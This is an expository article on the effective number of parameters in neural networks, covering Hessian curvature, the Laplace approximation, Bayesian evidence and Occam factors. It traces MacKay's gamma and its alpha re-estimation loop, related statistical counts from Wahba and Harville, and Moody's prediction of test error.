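# Effective dimensionality of neural networks: how many weight directions the data determine

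## Parameters, curvature and Bayes' rule

The effective dimensionality of a neural network is the number of directions in the space of its weights that the training data determine. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training means setting those numbers from examples. Weight space has one axis per weight, so a trained network is a point in it. Networks often have more weights than training examples. Many of these networks still do well on new examples, though their number of weights alone would suggest they should do badly. Effective dimensionality is an attempt to explain this by counting the directions the data determine instead of the weights.

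Suppose a model has a thousand weights but its prediction uses only their sum. Raising one weight by 5 and lowering another by 5 leaves every prediction unchanged. Data can therefore determine only the sum, however much data there is, so the model effectively has one parameter. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, mention a model of this kind as a case where the number of parameters does not reflect the model's statistical behaviour.

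The *Weight Decay* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a milder case. Two thermometers side by side each read the true temperature plus a little independent noise, and a model predicts the room temperature from a weighted sum of the readings. The weights (1, 1) and (501, −499) both sum to 2, so they give identical predictions when the readings agree exactly. Otherwise, their predictions differ by 500 times the tiny gap between the readings. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights much more precisely than their difference.

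### Loss, overfitting and weight decay

Training minimises a loss, such as squared error, which measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the right answers. The average loss on the training examples is the training error. The expected loss on fresh examples from the same source is the generalisation error. Researchers cannot compute it exactly, so they estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training. A model overfits when it matches its training examples more closely than the source they came from.

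In a small sample, the difference between the thermometers' readings may correlate by chance with the noise in the answers. Plain least squares can then give weights like (501, −499), which reduce the training error slightly but predict badly on new readings. The usual remedy is weight decay, which adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for (1, 1) and 500,002 for (501, −499), so even a tiny penalty is enough to favor (1, 1).

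The textbook also includes a larger version of the experiment, with 200 inputs, 300 training examples and a lot of noise. The true weights have a loss of 0.5, and a model that ignores its inputs has a loss of 1.5. Without weight decay, the training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, well below the loss of the true weights, which means the model was memorising noise. Its loss on held-out examples fell to 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three passes through the data, then climbed, usually to between 1.1 and 1.9. With weight decay, the held-out loss ended at about 0.75 to 1.05. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss, without weight decay, would have done about as well, so weight decay mainly removed the need to work out when to stop.

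The number of weights doesn't explain any of this, since both runs had 200. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* notes more generally that a model's complexity depends on the range of values its parameters may take as well as on their number, and that some methods with infinitely many parameters still keep their complexity under control. Seeing what weight decay did to the 200 weights requires looking at the shape of the loss.

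### Curvature, one direction at a time

The loss of a two-weight model can be pictured as a height above a plane. Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* uses the bowl 0.1·x₁² + 2·x₂², whose lowest point is at zero. Its second derivative, or curvature, is 0.2 along the first axis and 4 along the second. A step of length 1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.1 along the first axis and by 2 along the second. If a rise of 0.1 is tolerable, the first weight can lie anywhere within 1 of its best value, but the second only within about 0.22.

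The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at a point. For this bowl it has 0.2 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the valley runs along an axis. Usually the valley runs at an angle to the axes, and the off-diagonal entries are not zero. The Hessian's eigenvectors are still perpendicular directions along which the bowl is a one-dimensional parabola, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. A model with k weights has k eigenvalues.

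In the thermometer example, one eigenvector changes both weights equally, and the other raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose the temperature, measured from its average, has variance 1, each thermometer adds noise of variance 0.01, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The first eigenvector then has eigenvalue 2.01 and the second has eigenvalue 0.01, a ratio of about 200. The thousand-weight model is an extreme case, with one positive eigenvalue, in the direction that moves all the weights equally, and 999 that are exactly zero.

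In the 200-weight experiment, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.04 to 3.2. Dive into Deep Learning measured how far the trained weights were from the true ones along each eigenvector. In one version of the run, the total squared error without weight decay was 1.49 along the 54 directions with the smallest eigenvalues and 0.52 along the other 146. Weight decay cut the first figure to 0.30 and the second only to 0.40. Most of the overfitting was therefore in the roughly one quarter of directions that the examples constrained least.

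### Prior, likelihood and posterior

"Shallow" has so far meant shallow compared with the other directions. To say whether the data determine a direction one needs something outside the data to compare the curvature with, and Bayes' rule supplies it. The physicist David MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), defines a model by two probability distributions. The prior gives the plausible values of the weights before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for a particular setting of the weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

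posterior = likelihood × prior / evidence

The evidence does not depend on the weights, and fitting a single model can ignore it.

Now take the prior on each weight to be a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero with variance 1/alpha. Alpha is the prior precision, precision being one over variance. Taking minus the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum:

−log posterior = data misfit + (alpha/2) × (sum of squared weights) + constant

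The first term of the loss, the data misfit, is minus the log likelihood. With Gaussian noise, it is the summed squared error divided by twice the noise variance. The second term is the weight-decay penalty. Minimizing their sum gives the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. MacKay applied this interpretation to neural networks in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991).

### The Laplace approximation

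A network's posterior is a complicated function of many variables. The Laplace approximation replaces it near its peak with a Gaussian. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) dates the underlying method to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774.

With one weight it takes three lines. At the peak ŵ the slope of −log posterior is zero. Its curvature there is h + alpha, where h is the curvature of the data misfit and alpha comes from the penalty. Dropping all the higher terms leaves

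posterior ≈ constant × exp(−½ (h + alpha)(w − ŵ)²)

which is a Gaussian of precision h + alpha. So the posterior precision is the data curvature plus the prior precision. If alpha = 1 and h = 99, the standard deviation of the weight shrinks from 1 to 0.1 when the data arrive. With h = 0.01 it shrinks from 1 to 0.995, and the data might as well not have been there.

With many weights, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector, because a prior with equal variance in all directions adds alpha to every eigenvalue. The posterior variance along the i-th eigenvector is 1/(h_i + alpha). A direction is determined when h_i is large compared with alpha, and flat when h_i is small compared with alpha. If the misfit is quadratic, the prior also moves the posterior peak. Along the i-th eigenvector, the peak sits at a fraction h_i/(h_i + alpha) of the value that best fits the data alone.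 The sum of these fractions is MacKay's effective number of parameters, gamma.

MacKay points out that the approximation is exact for models that are linear in their weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, and he expects it to improve with more data for other models. A neural network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which could give negative variances, so practitioners usually substitute the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix is the part of the Hessian built from first derivatives of the outputs, and it has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses it and chooses the prior precision by maximising an approximate evidence.

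The Laplace approximation still has two weaknesses. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that it can underfit severely, meaning that networks with weights drawn from the Gaussian fit the data much worse than the trained network does. One remedy is to make predictions with the network's linear expansion around the trained weights. The other weakness is that the result depends on how the weights are parameterized, because describing the same function in different coordinates changes the Hessian and therefore the Gaussian.

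### The evidence and the Occam factor

The evidence matters when comparing models. It is the probability a model assigns to the data after averaging over its prior on the weights. A model that could have produced many different data sets spreads its probability over all of them, so it assigns less to the one observed.

The textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) shows this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is "start somewhere and keep adding the same whole number", with both numbers between −50 and 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 settings gives the sequence, so the evidence is about 1 in 10,000. A rival theory computes each term from the last with a cubic formula whose three coefficients are fractions. It can also reproduce the sequence exactly, but only with a very particular choice of fractions, and its evidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The data favour the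 first theory by forty million to one, without any prior preference for simplicity. MacKay acknowledges that the exact odds depend on the ranges assumed for the numbers.

For a single continuous weight with a sharply peaked posterior, the average is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The ratio in brackets, called the Occam factor, is the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible given the data. It lowers the evidence for a model whose prior covered a wider range. With a Gaussian prior, the ratio of widths is √(alpha/(h + alpha)), and a second factor lowers the evidence a little further if the peak lies far from zero.

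For example, two models might describe 99 readings with noise of standard deviation 1. One fixes the true mean at zero, and the other makes it a free weight with a prior of standard deviation 1. Each reading adds 1 to the curvature, so h = 99, alpha = 1 and the ratio of posterior to prior width is 0.1. If the readings average 0.2, freeing the weight raises the likelihood by a factor of about 7.2. Multiplying this by the Occam factor of 0.098 gives an evidence ratio of 0.71 to 1, slightly against the extra weight. If the readings average 0.3, the likelihood rises by a factor of 86 and the evidence favours the extra weight by about 8 to 1.

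But if the prior's standard deviation is increased to 10, the second result drops to a ratio of 0.86 to 1. The posterior width is still about 0.1, so the data determine the weight just as well as before. The evidence is therefore sensitive to the prior's width even where the fitted weight is not. For this reason, MacKay insists on proper priors, whose total probability is finite, for any model comparison. An infinitely wide prior would make the Occam factor meaningless.

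### Notation, and a factor of n

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, k | Number of training examples; number of weights |
| h_i | Eigenvalue i of the Hessian of the data misfit, summed over all n examples |
| alpha | Prior precision, equal to the strength of weight decay on the summed misfit |
| gamma | MacKay's effective number of parameters |
| N_eff(H, z) | The same sum for any matrix H, with a chosen constant z in place of alpha |
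| lambda (no index) | The learning coefficient, a different measure of flatness |

Notation varies between papers. Both MacKay and Maddox et al. write lambda for the eigenvalues. Maddox et al. also write the prior variance as alpha squared, so their alpha⁻² is the alpha in the table.

The table uses the summed loss, but most training code averages the loss over the n examples, which divides every eigenvalue by n. The penalty must then be divided by n too. In the 200-weight experiment, the noise variance was 1 and the prior standard deviation was 0.1, so alpha was 100 for the summed loss, and the matching penalty for the averaged loss was 100/300, or one third. The largest eigenvalue of the averaged loss was 3.2, which corresponds to h = 960 for the summed loss. Comparing 960 with 100, or 3.2 with one third, shows that this direction is about 91% determined. Comparing 3.2 with 100 would mix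 the two scales and give 3%, making the direction wrongly appear flat.

The choice between summed and averaged loss can also be deliberate. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, compared the two on a small regression network with 2,701 weights. They kept only the steepest directions of the Laplace approximation, adding them one by one until the 90% intervals covered at least 90% of held-out points. With the standard summed loss, this took 31 directions for 50 training examples and 43 for 1,000. With the averaged loss, it took 2 in both cases.

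This is because, under the summed loss, the posterior keeps narrowing along the steep directions as n grows, so the method has to include weakly constrained directions to get enough spread. Averaging the loss stops the narrowing because it gives a thousand examples the same total weight as one. As Edeling and Coveney state, this departs from the ordinary use of Bayes' rule. Their 2 and 31 are the numbers of directions needed for well-calibrated intervals, not values of gamma.

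## Gull and MacKay count the well-determined parameters, 1988–1992

The examples so far took the prior precision alpha as known, but in practice a modeller usually doesn't know it, and often doesn't know the noise level either. MacKay illustrates the difficulty by fitting a curve to noisy points. If alpha is very large, the curve is nearly flat and misses the data, while a very small alpha lets it swing wildly from point to point and fit the noise. Gamma came out of the search for a rule that sets alpha and the noise level from the training data alone.

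Training error can't be used to choose alpha, because it is always lowest at alpha = 0. One alternative is to try many values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data, but this needs a lot of held-out data to be reliable. Another is to raise alpha until the remaining errors are as large as the noise would produce, which requires knowing the noise level. MacKay instead chose the alpha with the highest evidence, a method he took from image reconstruction.

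### Good measurements in blurred images

The abstract of *Bayesian Interpolation* credits its framework to Steve Gull and John Skilling, who reconstructed images from blurred and noisy measurements. Many different images fit such data about equally well. Gull presented the evidence-based rule for alpha at a 1988 meeting in Cambridge.

Gull and Skilling (1999), *Quantified Maximum Entropy MemSys5 Users' Manual*, describes the method their software uses. The prior probability of an image is proportional to exp(alpha × S), where S is an entropy that is zero for a default image, often a uniform one, and negative for every other image. A large alpha therefore keeps the reconstruction close to the default. The program starts with a large alpha and lowers it step by step, and the structure that the data support well appears in the image first.

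The question is when to stop. The older rule, which the manual labels "historic", stops when chi-squared equals the number of data. Chi-squared is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by the noise variance, so it is twice the data misfit. The newer rule stops when

−2 × alpha × S = sum of h_i / (h_i + alpha)

The left side measures how much structure the image has acquired. The right side has the same form as gamma, and Gull and Skilling call it the number of "good" measurements.

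MacKay, then a doctoral student at Caltech, applied this to curve fitting and neural networks. His thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (MacKay, 1992), lists a measure of "the effective number of well-determined parameters" among its results.

### Deriving gamma

For a model that is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the derivation is exact. Let ŵ be the most probable weights for a given alpha, |ŵ|² the sum of their squares, and σ² the noise variance. Let A be the posterior precision matrix, which is the Hessian of the data misfit with alpha added to each diagonal entry. Averaging the likelihood over the prior is then a Gaussian integral, and its logarithm is

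log evidence = −½ chi-squared − ½ alpha |ŵ|² − ½ log det A + ½ k log alpha − ½ n log(2πσ²)

The first term favours a small alpha, because a looser prior allows a closer fit. The next three make up the log of the Occam factor for all k weights together. Lowering alpha widens the prior and reduces ½ k log alpha. The best alpha balances the two effects.

Some priors are wider in some directions than others. For example, a penalty on a curve's roughness restricts some combinations of weights much more than others. Following Gull, MacKay rotates the axes to line up with the penalty, then stretches them until the prior has the same width in every direction. Further rotation leaves this prior unchanged, so he can then align the axes with the eigenvectors of the data misfit. Along these axes A is diagonal, with entries h_i + alpha, so log det A is the sum of log(h_i + alpha).

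Now differentiate the log evidence with respect to alpha. The weights ŵ also move when alpha changes, but they minimise the sum of the misfit and the penalty, so to first order their movement has no effect on that sum. Three terms remain:

- the penalty gives −½ |ŵ|²
- the determinant gives −½ times the sum of 1/(h_i + alpha), which is −½ Trace(A⁻¹)
- the prior's normalisation gives k/(2 alpha)

Setting their total to zero and multiplying by 2 alpha gives

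alpha |ŵ|² = k − alpha Trace(A⁻¹)

The right side is a sum over k directions of 1 − alpha/(h_i + alpha), and each of those terms equals h_i/(h_i + alpha). So the best alpha satisfies

alpha |ŵ|² = gamma, where gamma = sum of h_i / (h_i + alpha)

When the misfit is not quadratic, as in a neural network, changing alpha shifts the weights, which changes the Hessian. The formula omits this change, so it is approximate in such cases.

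The condition can be rearranged as 1/alpha = |ŵ|²/gamma. Since 1/alpha is the variance of the prior, this is an ordinary variance estimate, a sum of squares divided by a number of samples. The divisor is gamma instead of k because the prior has pulled the undetermined weights nearly to zero, so they add almost nothing to the sum of squares and should not be counted.

If the true weights have variance 1/alpha, then along the i-th eigenvector the value that best fits the data alone has variance 1/alpha + 1/h_i, where 1/h_i comes from noise. The prior multiplies this value by h_i/(h_i + alpha), which makes its expected square, times alpha, equal to h_i/(h_i + alpha). The condition for the best alpha therefore requires the squared length of the fitted weights to equal its expected value if alpha were right.

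### Six eigenvalues

Suppose a model has six weights and its eigenvalues are 1000, 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The table gives each direction's contribution to gamma for three values of alpha.

| Eigenvalue h_i | alpha = 0.1 | alpha = 1 | alpha = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
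| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| **gamma** | **4.49** | **3.50** | **2.50** |

Gamma need not be a whole number, because a direction whose eigenvalue is close to alpha counts in part. It depends on the prior as well as the network and the data, so the same six eigenvalues can give 2.50 under one prior and 4.49 under another. Gamma rises to 6 as alpha goes to zero and falls to zero as alpha grows without limit.

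More data raises gamma just as a weaker prior does. Ten times as many examples of the same kind would multiply every eigenvalue by about ten. At alpha = 1, that would raise gamma from 3.50 to 4.49, the same as lowering alpha to 0.1. The increase is close to one direction only because these eigenvalues are a factor of ten apart. If hundreds of eigenvalues lay between 0.1 and 1, the same change in alpha could add a hundred or more to gamma.

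### The re-estimation loop

The condition for alpha doesn't give its value directly, since ŵ and gamma both depend on alpha. MacKay suggests solving it by repetition:

1. Find the most probable weights for the current alpha.
2. Compute gamma from the eigenvalues and the current alpha.
3. Replace alpha with gamma/|ŵ|², and go back to the first step until alpha stops changing.

MacKay's later paper *Hyperparameters* gives a small example that can be worked by hand. Someone measures a property of four widgets, once each, with noise of variance 1, and reads 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The model has one weight per widget, and all four eigenvalues are 1. When alpha starts at 1, each fitted value is half its reading, |ŵ|² is 9.04 and gamma is 2, so the new alpha is 2/9.04, or 0.221. Repeating the update gives 0.135, 0.126 and 0.125, and alpha settles at 0.124. Gamma is then about 3.56, and the fitted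 values are 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5.

Now suppose we add four widgets that nobody has measured. The model has eight weights instead of four, but the new eigenvalues are zero. The new weights add nothing to gamma or |ŵ|², so alpha stays at 0.124 and the estimates for the measured widgets don't change. A rule that divided by k, the number of weights, instead of gamma would have changed both alpha and those estimates.

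Buntine and Weigend, Strauss and colleagues, and Wolpert had proposed a procedure with this defect. It averages over all values of alpha and then finds the most probable weights. With a flat prior on log alpha, the resulting weights have an effective alpha of k/|ŵ|². MacKay tried the procedure on the widgets, allowing the prior standard deviation to range from 0.1 to 10. With four widgets, the effective alpha was 0.145, close to his own answer. With eight, it was 79.2, and the fitted values for the measured widgets shrank to at most 0.04, with error bars of only 0.11.

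Averaging over alpha is correct in principle, but it is a mistake to then treat the peak of the resulting distribution as typical of it. In 1,000 dimensions, a Gaussian's density at its centre is about 10²¹⁷ times its density in the shell where nearly all its probability lies. Narrow priors therefore produce enormous peaks near zero that contain very little probability. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026), which applies the loop to the last layer of a neural network, traces the difference to the determinant in the evidence, which turns k into gamma when it is kept.

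One objection is that the loop chooses the prior after seeing the data, and MacKay writes that he was unhappy about this at first. He answers that the real prior is a mixture over all values of alpha, and that using only the best value approximates this mixture well when the evidence has a single sharp peak. The uncertainty in log alpha is roughly √(2/gamma), so the peak is sharp when gamma is large. In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay says that a gamma of about 3 is often enough, because it fixes alpha to within a factor of about e, and predictions often change little over that range.

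With very weak data there may be no peak. In the four-widget case, the solution is alpha = 4/(sum of squared readings − 4). Noise alone would give a sum of 4 on average. If the sum is less than 4, the loop drives alpha to infinity and every fitted value to zero. Gull and Skilling accept this outcome for images too, as a sign that the data don't contain adequate evidence for departing from the default.

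Computing gamma is the slowest step for a large model, since finding all k eigenvalues takes on the order of k³ operations. But the loop requires only Trace(A⁻¹), which Skilling found a way to estimate using random vectors. If the entries of a vector r are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of rᵀA⁻¹r is Trace(A⁻¹), and computing A⁻¹r doesn't require inverting A. According to Gull and Skilling, one random vector is usually enough for a large data set, because the resulting error in gamma is smaller than about √gamma.

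The loop is still used in its original form, for example to set the regularisation strength in *Rotational Mapping and Regional Atmospheric Retrievals of Variable Brown Dwarfs* (2026). *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (2026) shows that the same type of update follows from expectation–maximisation, a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. For a single alpha, the expectation–maximisation update sets alpha to k divided by the average squared length of weight vectors drawn from the posterior. This average exceeds |ŵ|² by Trace(A⁻¹), so rearranging the equation recovers alpha |ŵ|² = gamma.

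### One unit of noise per determined direction

The noise variance σ² follows from the same evidence. Differentiating with respect to 1/σ² and setting the result to zero gives

chi-squared = n − gamma

or, equivalently, σ² = (sum of squared residuals)/(n − gamma). The loop can update σ² in each round along with alpha. The eigenvalues need rescaling when it does, because each h_i is proportional to 1/σ².

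A familiar special case is the standard deviation of n readings. If the true mean is known, the expected chi-squared around it is n. If the mean is estimated from the same readings, it fits some of their noise, and the expected chi-squared drops to n − 1. This is why calculators offer a standard deviation that divides by n − 1. For ordinary least squares with k free weights, the expected chi-squared is n − k.

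Gamma takes the place of k for a reason that can be shown geometrically. In a space with one axis per training example, the noise is a vector whose expected squared length is n in units of σ², one unit per axis. The axes can be rotated so that some of them line up with the changes in prediction that the weight eigenvectors produce. Along an axis that no weight can affect, the residual is pure noise and contributes 1 to chi-squared on average. Along an axis that belongs to a fully determined direction, the residual is zero because the fit follows the data exactly, including noise that the model cannot distinguish from signal.

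A partly determined direction falls between these cases. The fit reproduces only a fraction h_i/(h_i + alpha) of the data's component along its axis. If the true weights come from the assumed prior, the expected squared residual is 1 minus that fraction. Summing these residuals over all the axes gives n − gamma.

Unlike n − k, n − gamma never becomes negative. The Hessian of a linear model's data misfit has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, and each adds less than 1 to gamma, so gamma stays below n however many weights there are. With 60 weights and 37 examples, n − k would be −23, and the least-squares rule would give a negative variance.

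Adding the two conditions gives alpha |ŵ|² + chi-squared = n. Gull and Skilling describe this as a division of the data into good measurements, which shape the image, and "bad" ones, which serve only to fix the noise level. Chi-squared averages n over the whole posterior, but at the peak it is smaller by gamma. Because chi-squared rises with alpha, the historic rule, which requires chi-squared to equal n for the best-fitting image, makes alpha too large and the image too smooth.

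*Bayesian inference of flame impulse responses* (2026) estimates its noise level with the n − gamma rule to compare models with different numbers of parameters fairly. Its priors are wider in some directions than in others, so it uses eigenvalues that weight the sensitivity of the predictions in each direction by the width of the prior, which is equivalent to Gull's stretching of the axes.

### Older counts in statistics

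Statisticians already had the same number under other names. A smoothing spline is a curve that minimises the squared error plus a constant times a measure of its roughness. Its fitted values are a fixed matrix times the observed values. Grace Wahba's *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (2013) calls this the influence matrix. The matrix's trace adds up how far each fitted value moves when its own observation moves by one unit, so it measures how closely the curve follows the data. For least squares with k weights, the trace is k. In a 1983 paper, Wahba named the trace for splines the "equivalent degrees of freedom for signal". She later said it was a mistake to have made the definition so easy to miss.

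In ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, the trace matches gamma term by term. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) gives the trace as the sum of d_i²/(d_i² + penalty), where the d_i are the singular values of the input matrix. The summed misfit has eigenvalues h_i = d_i²/σ², and alpha is the penalty divided by σ². Dividing the numerator and denominator of each term by σ² gives h_i/(h_i + alpha).

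Wahba also had a way to choose the smoothing constant without knowing the noise level. Generalised cross-validation minimises the sum of squared residuals divided by the square of n minus the trace. For a ridge model the trace equals gamma, so the divisor is (n − gamma)². The method is derived from leaving out one example at a time and predicting it from the rest. It does not use the evidence, so it can choose a different amount of smoothing than maximising the evidence would, although both methods use gamma.

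*On the estimation of variance parameters in non-standard generalised linear mixed models* (Rodríguez-Álvarez, Durban and colleagues, 2018) traces the update for alpha to David Harville's work on random effects, such as differences between fields in a farming trial. Harville published it in 1977, fifteen years before *Bayesian Interpolation*. He estimated the variance of q effects by dividing their sum of squares by a number between 0 and q, then repeated the calculation with the new variance. The 2018 paper shows that the divisor is the trace of the matrix that produces the effects' part of the fitted values. If the model has a single set of effects and no other terms, Harville's update is 1/alpha = |ŵ|²/gamma.

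Both the formula and the loop existed before 1992. MacKay's contribution was to relate them to directions in weight space and to present the result to people training neural networks, who were used to counting weights.

### Sixty basis functions and 37 points

MacKay tested the choice of alpha on 37 noisy, unevenly spaced points from a curve with sharp corners. His model was a weighted sum of 60 identical, evenly spaced bumps, known as radial basis functions, with a penalty on the squared weights. He set the noise level to its true value, so the test concerned only alpha.

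At alpha = 6000 the fitted curve was much too smooth, and at a tiny alpha it oscillated between the points. The evidence peaked at alpha = 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation interval from 1.3 to 5.0. MacKay also computed the error on two separate test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set. The values of alpha that minimized the two test errors lay on either side of the evidence peak, and were further apart on a logarithmic scale than 1.3 and 5.0. On this problem, the evidence from 37 training points determined alpha more precisely than either of the larger test sets did, but this was a single artificial data set with a known noise level.

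Beyond a certain density, adding more bumps didn't lower the evidence, because their width already limited the curves the model could produce. For polynomials fitted to a second, smoother data set, the evidence was highest with 11 coefficients and then declined, because the extra terms allowed new curves. An extra weight therefore carries a penalty only if it lets the model predict something new.

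The evidence calculation assumes that the prior describes the problem reasonably well. If it doesn't, an alpha other than the one with the most evidence may give a lower test error. MacKay treats such a disagreement as a reason to look for a better prior. Gull had already done this in image reconstruction, where the evidence-based alpha gave disappointing pictures. The entropy prior treated neighbouring pixels as unrelated, so Gull introduced a new prior that allowed for correlations across the image. MacKay ran into a similar failure when he first applied the method to neural networks, which he trained to predict the position of a robot arm.

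## The count is tried on neural networks, 1991–1996

The networks in the robot-arm test had two inputs, a layer of H hidden units and two outputs. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a bias. Counting biases as weights, the network has 5H + 2 weights, or 102 with 20 hidden units.

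For the linear models of *Bayesian Interpolation*, the misfit is a single bowl with the same curvature everywhere, and each alpha has one best set of weights. A network's misfit has many minima, and training from different random starting weights usually ends in different ones. The curvature also varies with the weights, so the eigenvalues h_i, and therefore gamma, are properties of a particular trained solution rather than of the network's design. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can have different gammas.

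Some of the minima are copies of each other. Because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does swapping two hidden units along with their weights. A network with H hidden units therefore has H!·2^H copies of any solution, which is 8 for two hidden units and about 3.7 billion for ten. The copies all have the same eigenvalues and the same gamma.

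The Laplace approximation describes the posterior around only one minimum, and it can be inaccurate even there. If a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights have no effect on the predictions, so the curvature along them is zero. The input weights do affect the predictions once the output weight changes, but a quadratic centred on zero can't represent this. If all the unit's weights are small, the equivalent solution with their signs reversed is nearby, so Gaussians fitted to the two solutions overlap and count some of the same volume twice. Both problems are more likely in a network with more hidden units than the task needs.

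The evidence for a whole architecture would include the contributions of all the minima, even those no training run has found. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) therefore compares individual solutions. This also suits the way people use networks, since they measure the test error of a particular trained network. The symmetric copies matter little when the networks being compared are the same size, but they matter more between sizes, because going from 10 to 11 hidden units multiplies the number of copies by 22, which would add 3.1 to the log evidence of the architecture.

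### The robot arm

The task was to predict the two coordinates of a robot's hand from the angles of its two joints. MacKay generated 200 training pairs, giving 400 output values, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. He trained about 100 networks of various sizes, with up to 20 hidden units, and measured each one's error on test data.

MacKay plotted test error against training error and found that the networks that fitted the training data best did not predict best. The evidence was highest at 10 to 12 hidden units, or 52 to 62 weights. Chi-squared on the training data fell by about one unit for each additional determined parameter, which is the rate expected from fitting pure noise (chi-squared = n − gamma). It should have fallen faster if the extra directions had been capturing more of the arm's geometry.

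A fall of one in chi-squared raises the log evidence by 0.5, while the Occam factor for a direction with h_i = 99 alpha lowers it by 2.3. The evidence for a network therefore falls as it grows if the extra directions fit only noise, even though the training error keeps decreasing.

MacKay believed the Gaussian approximation failed beyond about 19 hidden units. A network of that size has 97 weights, so there were still about four output values per weight. The evidence values for the largest networks are the least reliable, and the drop on that side of the peak may be partly due to the approximation.

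### One decay constant was too few

In the first runs, many solutions with low evidence had low test error. MacKay traced the problem to the prior, which gave every weight in the network the same alpha.

Such a prior is suspect even without test results, because it makes the function learned in training depend on the choice of units. If someone records the joint angles in degrees instead of radians, the input weights must shrink by a factor of 57 for the network to compute the same function, while the output weights can stay the same. A single decay constant penalises this rescaled network differently from the original.

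A made-up example shows how much a single shared alpha can lower the evidence. Say a good solution has 20 input weights of size 0.3 and 20 output weights of size 3, all well determined. The best shared alpha is 40/181.8, or 0.22, which gives a prior standard deviation of 2.1, far too wide for the input weights and somewhat too narrow for the output weights. With separate alphas of 11.1 and 0.11, the evidence is about 10¹⁴ times higher. The data determine all 40 weights either way, so the predictions barely change.

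MacKay's repair was to use three constants, one for the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, one for the hidden units' biases, and one for the weights and biases of the outputs. Each class c has its own gamma:

gamma_c = k_c − alpha_c × Trace_c(A⁻¹)

Here k_c is the number of weights in the class, and the trace runs over only those weights. As before, the loop then sets each alpha_c to gamma_c divided by the sum of squares of the weights in its class. The three gammas add up to the number of determined directions in the whole network.

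With three constants, solutions with higher evidence also tended to have lower test error. MacKay calls this correlation "extremely good" and says it was much poorer with a single constant. The evidence was also higher under the new prior, so a modeller without a test set could have found the same change. But MacKay looked for a new prior because the evidence had disagreed with the test error, and he had only one artificial problem to try it on. He acknowledged that no theory yet connected the evidence to generalisation error.

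### Moody's prediction of test error

In *The Effective Number of Parameters* (1992), John Moody, then at Yale, looked for a formula that predicts the test error from the training error without using prior probabilities.

For least squares with k free weights the formula was already known. The fit absorbs k units of noise out of n, so the expected training error per example is σ²(1 − k/n). Now suppose someone measures the outputs again at the same inputs. The new noise contributes σ², and the old noise that the fit absorbed adds another σ²k/n. The test error therefore exceeds the training error by 2σ²k/n on average. Moody extended this to nonlinear models with weight decay:

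expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ² × p_eff / n

The effective number of parameters, p_eff, is the trace of an influence matrix like Wahba's, extended to nonlinear models. For squared error and ordinary weight decay, his general expression and MacKay's count can both be written as traces:

p_eff = Trace[G (H + alpha I)⁻¹]

gamma = Trace[H (H + alpha I)⁻¹]

H is the full Hessian of the data misfit, I is the identity matrix, and G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs. For a linear model, G and H are equal. MacKay describes the two counts as identical, which is true for linear models and approximately true where the outputs' curvature has little effect. The counts differ most clearly without weight decay. If all the eigenvalues are positive, gamma then equals k exactly, but p_eff generally doesn't for a nonlinear model that can't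 reproduce the true function.

Moody tested the formula by fitting a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped curves) to data from three sigmoids plus uniform noise. He drew ten training sets of 50 points, measured the average gap between training and test error, and solved for the effective number of parameters that would account for it. His full count agreed with this number within experimental error over the whole range of weight decay. A linearised count, which has the same form as MacKay's sum over eigenvalues, agreed only when the decay was very strong, so the curvature of the outputs mattered even in this small model. The test was a favourable one, however, because the model had the same form as the function that generated the data.

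In practice one has a single training set and an estimated noise variance. Putting these into the formula gives what Moody called the generalised prediction error, or GPE. On data like the robot arm's, with n = 400 and σ² = 0.0025, a network with an effective count of 50 would have an expected training error of about 0.0022. Adding the GPE's correction of 0.0006 gives a predicted test error of 0.0028.

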